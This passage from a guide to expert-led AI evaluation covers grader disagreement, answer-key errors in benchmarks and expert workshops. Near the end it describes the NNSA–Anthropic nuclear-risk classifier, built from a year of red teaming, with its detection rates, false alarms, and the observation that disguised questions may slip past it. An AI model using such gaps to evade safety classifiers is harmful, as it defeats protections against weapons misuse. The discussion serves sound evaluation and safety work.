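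The paper attributes the 81.8% to inconsistent judgement, but some of it must come from differences between responses, as when both physicians pass one response and both fail another. The split rate allows a rough estimate of the share due to disagreement. Pairs who split on 22.5% of cases produce a variance of 0.225 ÷ 2, or about 0.11, which is 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4 points for strictness from that leaves about 60 of the 82 points due to disagreement.

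It was hard to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and no two medical specialties differed reliably. A model that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than chance. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad responses and disagreed on borderline ones, partly because a split vote itself produces a middling pass rate. The pharmacy chain will probably find its disputed cases only through the double grading it already needs for the grader check.

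### Correcting agreement for chance

If physicians split on 22.5% of cases, they agree on 77.5%, but much of that is chance. Two graders who each pass 77% of responses at random would both pass 0.77 × 0.77 = 59% and both fail 0.23 × 0.23 = 5%, so they would agree about 65% of the time. The kappa formula from the grader check then gives:

kappa = (0.775 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

The physicians' agreement was therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. This figure is approximate because it treats every case as having two graders with the same pass rate, while some cases had up to five graders and some criteria were much easier to meet than others.

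The pass rate also affects how to interpret this agreement, as it does for the 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians. Agreement of 77.5% would give a kappa of 0.55 if half of the responses passed, but 0.12 if 85% did.

### Missing context and medical uncertainty

For some of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded whether anything was uncertain and why. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often graders disagreed in each group.

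| Type of conversation | Cases | Split verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Experts split in 28.0% of cases when context is missing and 13.2% when nothing is uncertain, an odds ratio of about 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06). For real medical uncertainty the odds ratio is 1.01, so experts split about as often as when nothing is uncertain.

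A likely explanation is that physicians can agree that a good response states what medicine doesn't know, but they fill in missing facts differently. Suppose a customer asks whether ibuprofen is safe with "my tablets". One pharmacist may picture a healthy adult on hay fever medicine, and another an older person with weak kidneys who takes ramipril. They would grade a plain "yes" differently even if they agreed on whether ibuprofen was safe for each patient.

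Uncertainty of all kinds explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreements would remain even if every conversation were complete. Nobody tested whether physicians would agree more once the missing facts were added. The incomplete conversations may also have been graded on different criteria from the complete ones, such as whether the response asks for more context. Physicians split on that group of criteria in 30.0% of cases.

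The study's main weakness is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. A one-to-one split doesn't show whether the profession is evenly divided or one physician holds a rare view. Some splits may also be lapses of attention, which the study can't detect because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread atypical breast biopsies and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. The pharmacy chain can measure how consistently its pharmacists grade by having two of them each regrade 20 responses a few weeks later, which takes four hours in total.

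### What to do with a split verdict

The right way to settle a disagreement between two graders depends on why they disagreed, so the team should first ask both for their reasons.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicate, by discussion or through another expert | Brings out facts that one grader missed | Takes expert time, and the most senior view may win |
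| Take a majority | Quick, with no meeting | Needs at least three graders and hides close votes |
| Drop the case | Leaves verdicts that experts agree on | Removes borderline cases, which may matter most |
| Add the missing context | Removes a cause of the disagreement | May remove what the case was meant to test |
| Report the spread | Keeps all the information | Leaves somebody else to decide what the score means |

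Adjudication works best when one answer is correct and somebody can find it, as with the 2,500 very hard academic questions that nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes audits in which several reviewers checked an answer and the question's writer could reply. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, about 18% of answers remained in dispute after this process. The figure would have been 25% if one reviewer's objection had been enough to count an answer as disputed. Question writers shouldn't have the last word, however, because an accepted question brought them co-authorship and sometimes a prize of up to $5,000.

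In the audit of *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models make decisions that fit a given character, three independent experts answered 176 questions without seeing the answer key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157. A fourth expert reviewed the other 19 and kept every keyed answer, but knew which answers were keyed and may have been biased toward them. An adjudicator should see the graders' reasons but not the official answer.

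A majority verdict can be less reliable than it looks. If 60% of pharmacists would pass a response, a majority of a three-pharmacist panel will pass it about 65% of the time and fail it about 35%. Dropping disputed cases can distort a test more seriously. HealthBench's physicians split on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, so a team that dropped every disputed case would lose about a quarter of its cases on that topic.

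The pharmacists could settle the ibuprofen question by naming the customer's tablets and conditions in the message. But if they want to test whether the chatbot asks about them, they should leave the message unchanged and rewrite the criterion as "asks which tablets the customer takes before saying yes".

Some disagreements remain because the pharmacists weigh risks differently, and the chain should report these. Suppose two pharmacists both pass 154 of 200 responses, both fail 16 and disagree on 30. The chatbot scores 77% if disputed responses count as failures and 92% if they count as passes. For a decision about children's doses, the chain should probably use the lower figure. To choose between two chatbots, it can calculate both figures for each and check whether the same one scores higher both times.

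### The highest meaningful score

Pairs of physicians agreed on 77.5% of HealthBench's cases. When they disagreed, a verdict could match only one of them, so even an ideal grader would match individual physicians at most about 89% of the time (77.5% plus half of the other 22.5%). The real limit is probably lower, because some pairs agreed by luck. If a model grader matches individual experts more often than this, the team should check whether its developers tuned it on the same experts' verdicts.

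GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 as HealthBench's grader also looks better given how much physicians disagree. When Borgohain and Mariathas compare physicians with each other, macro F1 ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. A grader that scored much higher might only have learned the habits of one group of physicians.

Disagreement also makes small gaps between models unreliable. Suppose one pharmacist grades 200 responses from each of two chatbots, which score 84% and 82%. An equally strict colleague who disagreed at the rate found in HealthBench would reverse about 45 verdicts for each chatbot. Most of these changes would cancel out, but each score would still typically move by about 3 percentage points (√45 is 6.7 responses out of 200), which could easily reverse the chatbots' ranking.

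With 5,000 responses, the typical movement falls to 0.7 points. A larger test doesn't help if the pharmacists disagree on principle, such as whether to send every customer with mild chest pain to hospital. The chatbot whose answers match the grader's view then scores higher, which is another reason to choose the graders carefully.

### When the model is right and the key is wrong

Experts can agree and still be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and the answers are hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, solved 49 of the 50.

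At first the researchers thought that Astra had also failed several of those 49. They consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in every such case. The paper doesn't give the number of these cases. If there were four, the original key would have put Astra at 90% instead of 98%.

Two separate calculations rarely reach the same unguessable answer by chance, so the corrections are convincing. Having a specialist redo the calculation without seeing the model's answer would be even safer, because someone who knows the expected answer may steer the calculation toward it. An automated analysis after the final runs also found two questions that didn't specify a convention, and the key now includes the answer under each convention the models used.

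### Error rates in other answer keys

Audits of other tests have found many errors, including in questions that experts wrote and reviewed. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians who had not written the problems reviewed them blind, yet a second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions, according to systems-analysis.ru. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch AI later reviewed the whole set with the help of AI. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Digital Applied (2026), and scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar.

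In physics, faculty and graduate researchers audited six benchmarks, each working in their own subfield (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*). FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, compared the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with published papers (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all of HLE.

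An emergency physician audited the reference answers for *ClinicalBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about patients' hospital records. Another audit, *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), found that a program for calculating tax answers omitted the rule that one line can't fall below zero.

| Test | Who checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with AI assistance | Errors in 42% of 350 problems |
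| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter physics) | Physicists working with Ansari and colleagues | Faults in 30 of 50 questions |
| HLE, 321 chemistry and biology questions | FutureHouse's AI agent and outside experts | About 30% of answers contradicted by published papers, and 20% open to interpretation |
| HLE, all 2,500 questions | Expert teams, with model cross-checks | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
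| ClinicalBench, 241 records | One physician | 29.5% of answers wrong, and 19.5% in need of revision |
| RuleArena Tax | Researchers who restored the missing rule | 27 of 300 answers changed |

These rates aren't directly comparable. Zhai and colleagues also revised questions where only the explanation was faulty, a flaw that doesn't affect a model's score. The ClinicalBench figure is based on one person's judgement and counts most questions twice. Estimates for HLE's biology and chemistry questions range from about 18% to 30%, depending partly on how many experts have to object and whether the question's author can reply.

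Ansari and colleagues also traced the cause of 308 apparent model errors across the six benchmarks. The question or the answer key was at fault in 194 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in only 19. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

In four of the six audits, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed on every attempt, so these figures do not mean that 63% of physics questions are faulty. Reviewing only missed questions also inflates the corrected scores. On HLE's physics questions, the audit removed 86 of 202, and Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If Sol had earned nothing on the removed questions, dropping them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but any faulty question that Sol got "right" stayed in.

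### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

HLE's organisers sent a question to reviewers only if leading models had failed it, and reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Keeping only the questions that models fail can raise the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 5% have a wrong key. If models solve 80% of the sound questions and never match a wrong key, 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. The pharmacy chain would run the same risk if it kept only the cases that its chatbot fails.

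Older tests without such a filter seem to have lower error rates. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites estimates of 6.49% for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and at least 3.3% on average across ten other test sets. It also notes that errors in the answer key limit scores on an Arabic counterpart, ArabicMMLU, to about 96%. A model that scored 99% there would be reproducing the key's mistakes, so it would probably have seen the key.

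### Checking a key when the model may know more

Once a model performs as well as the people who wrote the key, a mismatch between its answer and the key is a reason to check both. Some errors can be found before any model is tested. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) required contributors to write out a full solution, although it wasn't used in scoring. In several cases, writing the solution revealed a mistake in the original question.

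Models can help decide which answers an expert should recheck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and a manual review confirmed that two had wrong answer keys. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question. In the audit of *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, experts reviewed 462 flagged questions, corrected 112 and left 350 unchanged. If the team had adopted the models' answers without this review, it could have given many sound questions wrong answer keys.

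A statistical check can find less obvious errors. Models that do well on a whole test usually do well on each question, so a question that breaks this pattern is worth checking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this check to choose 50 suspicious questions per benchmark for expert review. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the expert found 16 invalid questions that earlier revisions had missed.

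An expert should also review a random sample of the questions that the models got "right", much as in the grader check. This matters especially in medicine, where a model and a pharmacist may have learned the same outdated advice.

For each question under review, the expert should first work out an answer alone, then compare it with the key and the model's answer without knowing which is which. If the three answers differ, the team needs an independent check to settle the question. A physicist might do a fresh calculation, while a pharmacist might consult the current guideline or ask the prescriber what dose was intended. If the question still can't be settled, the team can label it uncertain, as Zhai and colleagues did with 689 questions, and report its results separately.

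People should also make the repairs, or at least check them. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model rewrote faulty questions, and an automated check found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions. That check can be wrong, but the rate is high enough to rule out unsupervised repair. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams propose corrections independently, then had other experts choose between the corrections or combine them.

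Evaluators who correct an answer key have to score every model again, as they would after revising a rubric, and the corrections don't help all models equally. Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 5.6 percentage points on the original HLE and by 3.5 on the corrected version. Publishing both sets of scores, with a list of the changed answers, lets outsiders see how much of a model's improvement came from the corrections.

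## Running a joint team day to day

Somebody has to organise the time experts spend on double grading, rubric revisions and rechecks of the answer key, but few researchers have watched a team do this. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* describes how a university team's plans for working with experts changed over twelve weeks, as recorded by a researcher who joined the team.

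### Twelve weeks with a university team

The team was building InstructAI, a chatbot that advises university lecturers on teaching. The university's teaching centre already gave such advice in person, and its consultants were among the domain experts. A scholar at the centre set the requirements. The three developers were a user-experience project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer. Between June and August 2025 the researcher attended their daily meetings, read their messages, logged 70.8 hours of observation and, near the end, interviewed developers and experts.

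The developers wanted "gold standard" conversations, showing how a good consultant responds, to train the model and to judge its answers against. They first considered recording real consultations, but decided against it because recording might have discouraged lecturers from speaking openly, and the centre would have had to obtain consent with no direct benefit. They then staged some consultations, but could recruit only four participants. The transcripts were full of short replies and filler words, and people don't talk to a consultant the way they type to a chatbot.

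The developers then built a simulator, a chatbot that played a lecturer with a problem. Eighteen experts responded to it in their own time for hourly pay, producing over 130 dialogues. That was enough for evaluation but not for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues in the same style. The developers were short of time and trained the model on the synthetic dialogues without evaluating them first. If the trained model later gave poor advice, they would have had trouble telling whether the cause was the experts' dialogues, the synthetic ones or the training.

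The team also needed criteria for a model grader. The developers drafted some from online advice about good teaching consultations, but found them too generic. The project manager guessed that the draft would get them to six out of ten and that experts could get them to nine. The team held three 90-minute workshops with two paid experts in each, using nine hours of experts' time in total. In each workshop, the experts heard about the project and the model grader, revised the draft in a shared document, compared the chatbot's answers with the grader's scores, and then tried the chatbot.

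### What went wrong in the workshops

The developers had asked the experts to judge the criteria, but the experts kept judging the chatbot. One said, "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing." The mistake is easy to make because one AI system answers, a second scores the answer, and the experts have to improve the second system's instructions while reading the first system's output.

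The introduction at the start did not prevent this. The experts began to understand the grader's role only when they saw sample scores with the grader's reasons, after they had already revised the draft once.

The experts also couldn't see how their edits affected the scores. When they disagreed with a score, they clarified the wording, refined the scale or added context, but nobody could rerun the grader during the session. Their edits stayed small, but they couldn't test whether larger ones would have worked better, so a developer could be wrong to take the small edits as approval of the draft. One expert asked for live editing so they could watch the scores change. Another found the session intense and wanted the criteria beforehand, so they would have time to connect them to their own work.

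These problems come from one team at one university, and the researcher who led the analysis was a member of that team. The study can't show how common such problems are, but guarding against all of them takes little effort.

### A workshop procedure

The schedule below adapts the team's workshop for two pharmacists and a developer. It moves the worked example to the start and adds live rescoring.

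| When | What happens | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A week before | The pharmacists receive five customer messages and write down what a good answer needs. They then receive the draft criteria. (30 minutes) | Too little time to connect the criteria to their work |
| First 15 minutes | The developer shows one message, one response, one criterion and the grader's verdict with its reason, then changes the criterion and reruns the grader | Confusion about what the grader does |
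| Next 50 minutes | The pharmacists judge responses before seeing the grader's verdicts, discuss mismatches, edit the criteria and rerun the grader after each edit | Edits with no visible effect |
| Last 25 minutes | Everyone checks the new criteria on ten responses that nobody has discussed | Edits that suit only the examples in the room |
| A week later | The pharmacists reread the criteria and raise second thoughts (30 minutes) | Too little time to reflect |

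The pharmacists should return their own lists before the developer sends the draft, so that it doesn't limit what they think of.

The team can keep a second table on the wall during the session to help distinguish the chatbot from the criteria, and use it for one criterion at a time.

| Pharmacist's view of the response on this point | Grader's verdict | What needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Pass | Nothing |
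| Bad | Fail | The chatbot |
| Bad | Pass | The criterion or the grader |
| Good | Fail | The criterion or the grader |

Without the table, a pharmacist who reads a terrible answer will want to change something, even if the grader has already failed that answer. The developer can note the complaint for whoever maintains the chatbot and move on to the next response.

For live rescoring, the developer needs a fixed set of perhaps 20 responses and a screen that shows which verdicts changed. Suppose the pharmacists add "without conditions" to the criterion about emergency help, and four responses go from pass to fail. The pharmacists read those four and decide whether that is what they intended. Some verdicts may change even though the edit shouldn't affect them. The university team's technical lead found that scores could change when anything else in the grader's prompt changed, even at the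 setting meant to keep them consistent. The developer should therefore run the grader several times before the workshop, first with the criteria unchanged and then with rewordings that keep the same meaning. If two verdicts in 20 usually change in these runs, the pharmacists shouldn't read much into two changes after an edit.

Each pharmacist spends two and a half hours on a workshop, including preparation and follow-up, so three workshops with two pharmacists take 15 hours. Grading the pilot responses takes another 12, for a total of 27 of the 30 hours set aside for revisions in the balanced plan. Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, but the team can run a rough check by comparing how often the grader matched the pharmacists under the old and new criteria on the 30 responses from the three workshops that were not discussed.

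### Tired experts and developers who stand in for them

The experts who talked to the simulator found it repetitive. One worked for 15 to 20 minutes at a time, got through two or three dialogues before the problems began to repeat, and then looked for more interesting problems. This helps an expert stay attentive, but it also changes the sample, because common problems get fewer expert answers than unusual ones. A model grader had earlier rated the simulated lecturers' dialogues good to excellent, on criteria that included the breadth of their concerns. If it graded one dialogue at a time, it could not have detected repetition between them.

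The same expert suggested speaking instead of typing. That would probably be less tiring, but as the staged consultations show, somebody has to clean the transcripts. A language model can do much of the cleaning if the expert checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

Rating was even more tedious. For each response, the experts had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a score and a justification. The team soon moved this job to the developers, who reasoned that the workshops had taught them how experts would apply the criteria and that they could at least catch obvious errors.

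There is a good case for this decision. The experts had other jobs, and the developers were available every day. The project manager thought a workshop was the only way to get experts to concentrate on the criteria. A developer's rating today may also be more useful than an expert's rating that arrives after the team has replaced the model.

The team then adjusted the model grader's prompt until its rankings came closer to the ratings by experts and developers. This partly fitted the grader to the developers' idea of what an expert would say. If the developers had misunderstood a criterion, the grader could have reproduced their mistake, and the agreement between them would have looked reassuring.

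A pharmacy team can find out how much of the pharmacists' grading its developers can take on by having a developer and a pharmacist independently grade the same 50 responses. This takes about five hours of the pharmacist's time. If the developer catches nearly every response the pharmacist fails, developers can do the first screening and send a pharmacist any responses they are unsure about. The team still shouldn't use developers' ratings as the human ratings it checks the model grader against.

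That check has a fatigue problem of its own. It needs 600 gradings, and if two pharmacists share them, each spends 30 hours grading. In half-hour sittings of five responses, that is 60 sittings. With six pharmacists it is 20 sittings each, or two a week for ten weeks, and two different people can still grade every response. Some further changes would make the work lighter:

- Developers mark in advance which criteria apply to each message.
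- Pharmacists give a reason only when a response fails.
- A script mixes the topics and assigns the responses, so that nobody chooses the interesting ones.

Repeating a few early responses late in the same week would show if tiredness is changing the verdicts.

### Criteria that every model meets

The university team used its criteria to compare its own chatbot with a standard GPT model. If both got perfect scores on a criterion, the technical lead thought it might be unimportant and tried another.

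This makes sense for a comparison. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and both models always meet eight of them. If one model scores 20 percentage points higher on each of the other two, its overall score is only four points higher, a difference that could easily be missed in a small test.

Removing such criteria is a mistake when the team is deciding whether a system is ready. If two chatbots both tell every customer with a swollen tongue to get emergency help, the pharmacy chain wants to know that, and to know if next month's version stops doing it. The team can leave the criterion out of the comparison score and still run it on every new version, which costs almost nothing because a model does the grading.

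A perfect score can also come from a lenient grader. Before retiring a criterion, the developer should give the grader an answer that clearly violates it, much as Gumus sent empty answers to the grader for EvidenceAgentBench. A team that picks criteria by looking at scores may end up keeping the ones that favour its own model. It is safer to choose the criteria on one set of responses, have a pharmacist approve each removal, and report the comparison on another set.

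### Who owns the experts' methods

The repetitive simulator also made experts think about what they were giving away. "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks," one said. Most doubted that a chatbot could replace them, because lecturers confide in consultants about problems that could damage their careers. But they worried about losing control of their methods once a system included them. They had agreed to help partly because they trusted the university, and said they would have been less comfortable working for a company.

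The worry had some basis. The team had collected the dialogues for training as well as evaluation, then modeled the chatbot's synthetic training dialogues on them. Each step made it harder to trace a piece of advice to the consultant who wrote it. These were all approved uses of the data, but the experts were still worried despite having formally consented.

Researchers had described similar problems long before. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who observed builders of expert systems in the 1980s, argued that they treated knowledge as something to extract from a specialist's head, and so missed much of what people know through practice and contact with colleagues. In *Ghost Work* (2019), Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri described the hidden workers who label data and moderate content for services that look automatic. Nithya Sambasivan and Rajesh Veeraraghavan interviewed AI developers for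 *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022) and found that the developers often reduced domain experts to data collectors.

The university study differs because its experts helped write the criteria, but its researchers still think experts could end up as "invisible data providers". *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* proposes consent forms that state whether a contribution will be used for training, evaluation or deployment, and licence-like agreements that limit who may use it. Experts might also receive authorship, acknowledgement or a share of the rights to later systems. They would review synthetic examples and check regularly how the project was using their work.

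The table turns these proposals into terms that a pharmacy chain could offer.

| Question | Possible term | What the chain gives up |
|---|---|---|
| May developers train on the material? | Only under a separate agreement, made before any training | A ready source of training data |
| Who may use it? | The chain and one named contractor | Outsiders can't rerun the test |
| Who gets credit? | Every pharmacist who wants it, by name | Little, though named experts may defend their own criteria |
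| What does the pay cover? | Preparation, meetings, grading and rework at one rate | Some of the budget for new cases |
| What happens later? | Pharmacists review synthetic cases and major changes twice a year | A few expert hours each time |

The training term matters most, because what a model has learned from a file is hard to remove, even after the developer deletes the file. The term also keeps the model from being trained on the pharmacists' cases and ideal answers, or on close imitations of them, which would contaminate the test. It serves both the experts and the evaluators, but a developer with too little training data will be tempted to ignore their interests.

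Crediting experts can give them a reason to defend a doubtful answer, as co-authorship did for Humanity's Last Exam. Shared rights are harder to arrange. Eighteen experts contributed to the simulator dialogues, and there is no obvious way to work out what one consultant's seven dialogues are worth in a finished chatbot. Good hourly pay and a clear limit on how the experts' work can be used are more realistic for a small project.

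### Hiring experts through a platform

Many AI companies now get their experts from platforms that recruit professionals by the thousand, such as Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places tens of thousands of experts, including doctors, lawyers and social workers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Horgan's *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026) quotes an email from late November 2026 in which Mercor invited a science journalist to write prompts and reference answers and to grade models' output.

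Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, the pharmacy chain's 200 expert hours would cost $80,000 instead of $20,000.

Typical earnings look much lower. Mercor was paying out over $1.5 million a day in late 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, and the company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If both figures describe roughly the same period, the average is around $350 per person per week, which is less than one hour at the attorneys' rate. Most people must be getting few hours, low rates or both. Rates can also fall. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor ended thousands of contracts and then restarted the work at lower pay.

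The figure of 30,000 comes from 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine. The article is about a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost work to AI. She joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, which took several hours per task. The managers called the customer "the client" and didn't tell her whose model it was or what the project was for. The project stopped after her second day, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer, to grade conversations with a chatbot, came on a Sunday, with an induction 45 minutes after signing. She accepted and graded until she had to sleep.

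Someone who writes test cases without knowing what the system is for can't say which errors matter most, and a grader who works until exhausted will probably miss errors. The secrecy is contractual. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes "hefty non-disclosure agreements" and reports that developers use contractors' scoring guides both to teach models and to evaluate them. Developers have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since a leaked test case loses its value. But they can keep the cases confidential and still tell the people who write them what the system will do and whether their scoring guides will be used to train it.

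Confidential material can also leak in the other direction. Some contractors do this work alongside a regular job, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, acknowledged that trade secrets could be compromised given how much work people submit, according to Slashdot's summary. One lawsuit alleges that the company trained clients' models on material that other firms may own, shared data from monitoring contractors' computers with clients, and used recorded job interviews to train AI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports these allegations and Mercor's reply that it strongly disputes them. A pharmacist hired this way might base a test case on a real patient. The chain should ask where every case came from and remove identifying details before anyone uploads it.

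Other disputes concern employment status and pay:

- In May 2025 a proposed class action accused Surge AI of wrongly treating annotators as independent contractors, which cost them protections such as minimum wage and overtime (Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025)).
- A suit a year later made a similar claim on behalf of more than 30,000 people at a startup that supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reports Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*.
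- Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle such claims, according to the law firm page King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*.
- Handshake AI suspended contractors on OpenAI projects and withheld thousands of dollars. It cited contract violations, including tasks that took longer than its benchmarks (Business Insider's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding*).

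The lawsuits contain allegations, and a settlement doesn't establish who was right. But the last dispute bears directly on quality, because people who can lose their pay for taking too long on a task have a reason to reuse old criteria and skip checking a guideline. A team that buys rubrics from a platform should ask how the platform enforces time limits.

The chain should also ask who the writers are. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who work extra hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A recent pharmacy graduate may know the guidelines very well but have little experience of what customers misunderstand. That hardly matters for storage advice, but the chain needs someone who has worked at a counter for cases like the customer who mentions black stools in passing.

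Demand for this work may last for some time. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 29 benchmarks and finds that only 208 of 923 US occupations have a task with at least five test prompts. For healthcare practitioners, it's 12 of 89 occupations. Mercor profits from filling such gaps. Its map also covers only public benchmarks that test AI agents and that models haven't yet mastered. These criteria probably exclude single-reply tests such as HealthBench, so the map understates how much testing exists in medicine.

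## Working across organisations

The pharmacy chain pays everyone who works on its evaluation, so its managers can decide who writes the questions and what happens to the results. A government agency and an AI company have no shared manager, so they have to agree on who chooses the questions, who sees the results and who may publish them. The experts can lose influence over any of these decisions.

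### Recognising dangerous nuclear questions

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop others from acquiring them. Its staff know which questions would help somebody build a weapon, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic has the conversations where such questions might appear, but it has to protect its users' data. In August 2025, the NNSA and Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the classifier is meant to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

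Anthropic describes how the two sides divided the work:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment.
2. They drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated test prompts from the NNSA's examples, ran the classifier on them and sent the NNSA the results. It used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
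5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

The NNSA decided what counts as dangerous, and both sides saw the test results. Because the prompts were invented, the NNSA didn't have to release secrets and Anthropic didn't have to release conversations.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful (an overall error rate of 3.8% divided by a miss rate of 5.2%). With 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. Flagging none of 80 harmless prompts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms in every million harmless conversations.

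The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic ran it on real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A system that summarises several flagged conversations together then identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. Their prompts were deliberately concerning, so this is weaker evidence that it would catch a cautious person who disguises their question.

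Conversations that the system should have flagged but didn't are harder to find. Anthropic can read flagged conversations but lacks the classified knowledge to judge all of them, while the NNSA has that knowledge but doesn't have the conversations. NNSA staff could partly solve this problem by sending their own new questions to the live system and telling Anthropic only what share it caught.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic published the classifier's scores but not the list of signs, which would show people what to avoid, and it did not report the findings from the year of red teaming.

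A hospital that can't release patient records could use the method. Its clinicians would list warning signs, a developer would generate invented cases from the list, and the clinicians would check the labels. The hospital should then run a final test in-house on real records, since invented cases tend to be clearer than real ones.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Virologists have a similar problem, because the skills that help a laboratory develop a vaccine can also help someone do harm. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. Jasper Götting and colleagues, from organisations including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, introduced it in April 2025.

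Dozens of virologists with doctorates supplied the material for 322 questions, many of which include images. They concentrated on practical knowledge that people pick up in the lab and rarely write down. Direct interviews tend to miss this knowledge, but asking about a failed experiment can reach it. The AI researchers designed the format, ran the questions on different models and compared the results with those of human experts. The team didn't put the full set online, which limits both misuse and contamination.

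To answer a question correctly, a person or model must select every true statement from a list and no false ones. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists.

A question counts as correct only if all five statements are judged correctly, so the experts' score looks worse than it is. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time would get all five right on only 24% of questions (0.75^5). This format makes guessing nearly useless, since five statements allow 32 possible selections, but it also leads readers who don't know the scoring rule to underestimate competent virologists.

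Low expert scores could also mean that the answer key is wrong. But models that hadn't seen the key would rarely match its errors unless they had learned the same ones.

Models have been ahead of the experts for more than a year and a half. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, places the language model Beam among the highest-performing models on the test. The report used only the 107 questions without images, out of 279 in its version of the benchmark. Experts had scored 21.1% on those questions. With 107 questions, the margin of error for a model that scores 50% is more than nine percentage points, so small gaps between the leading models mean little.

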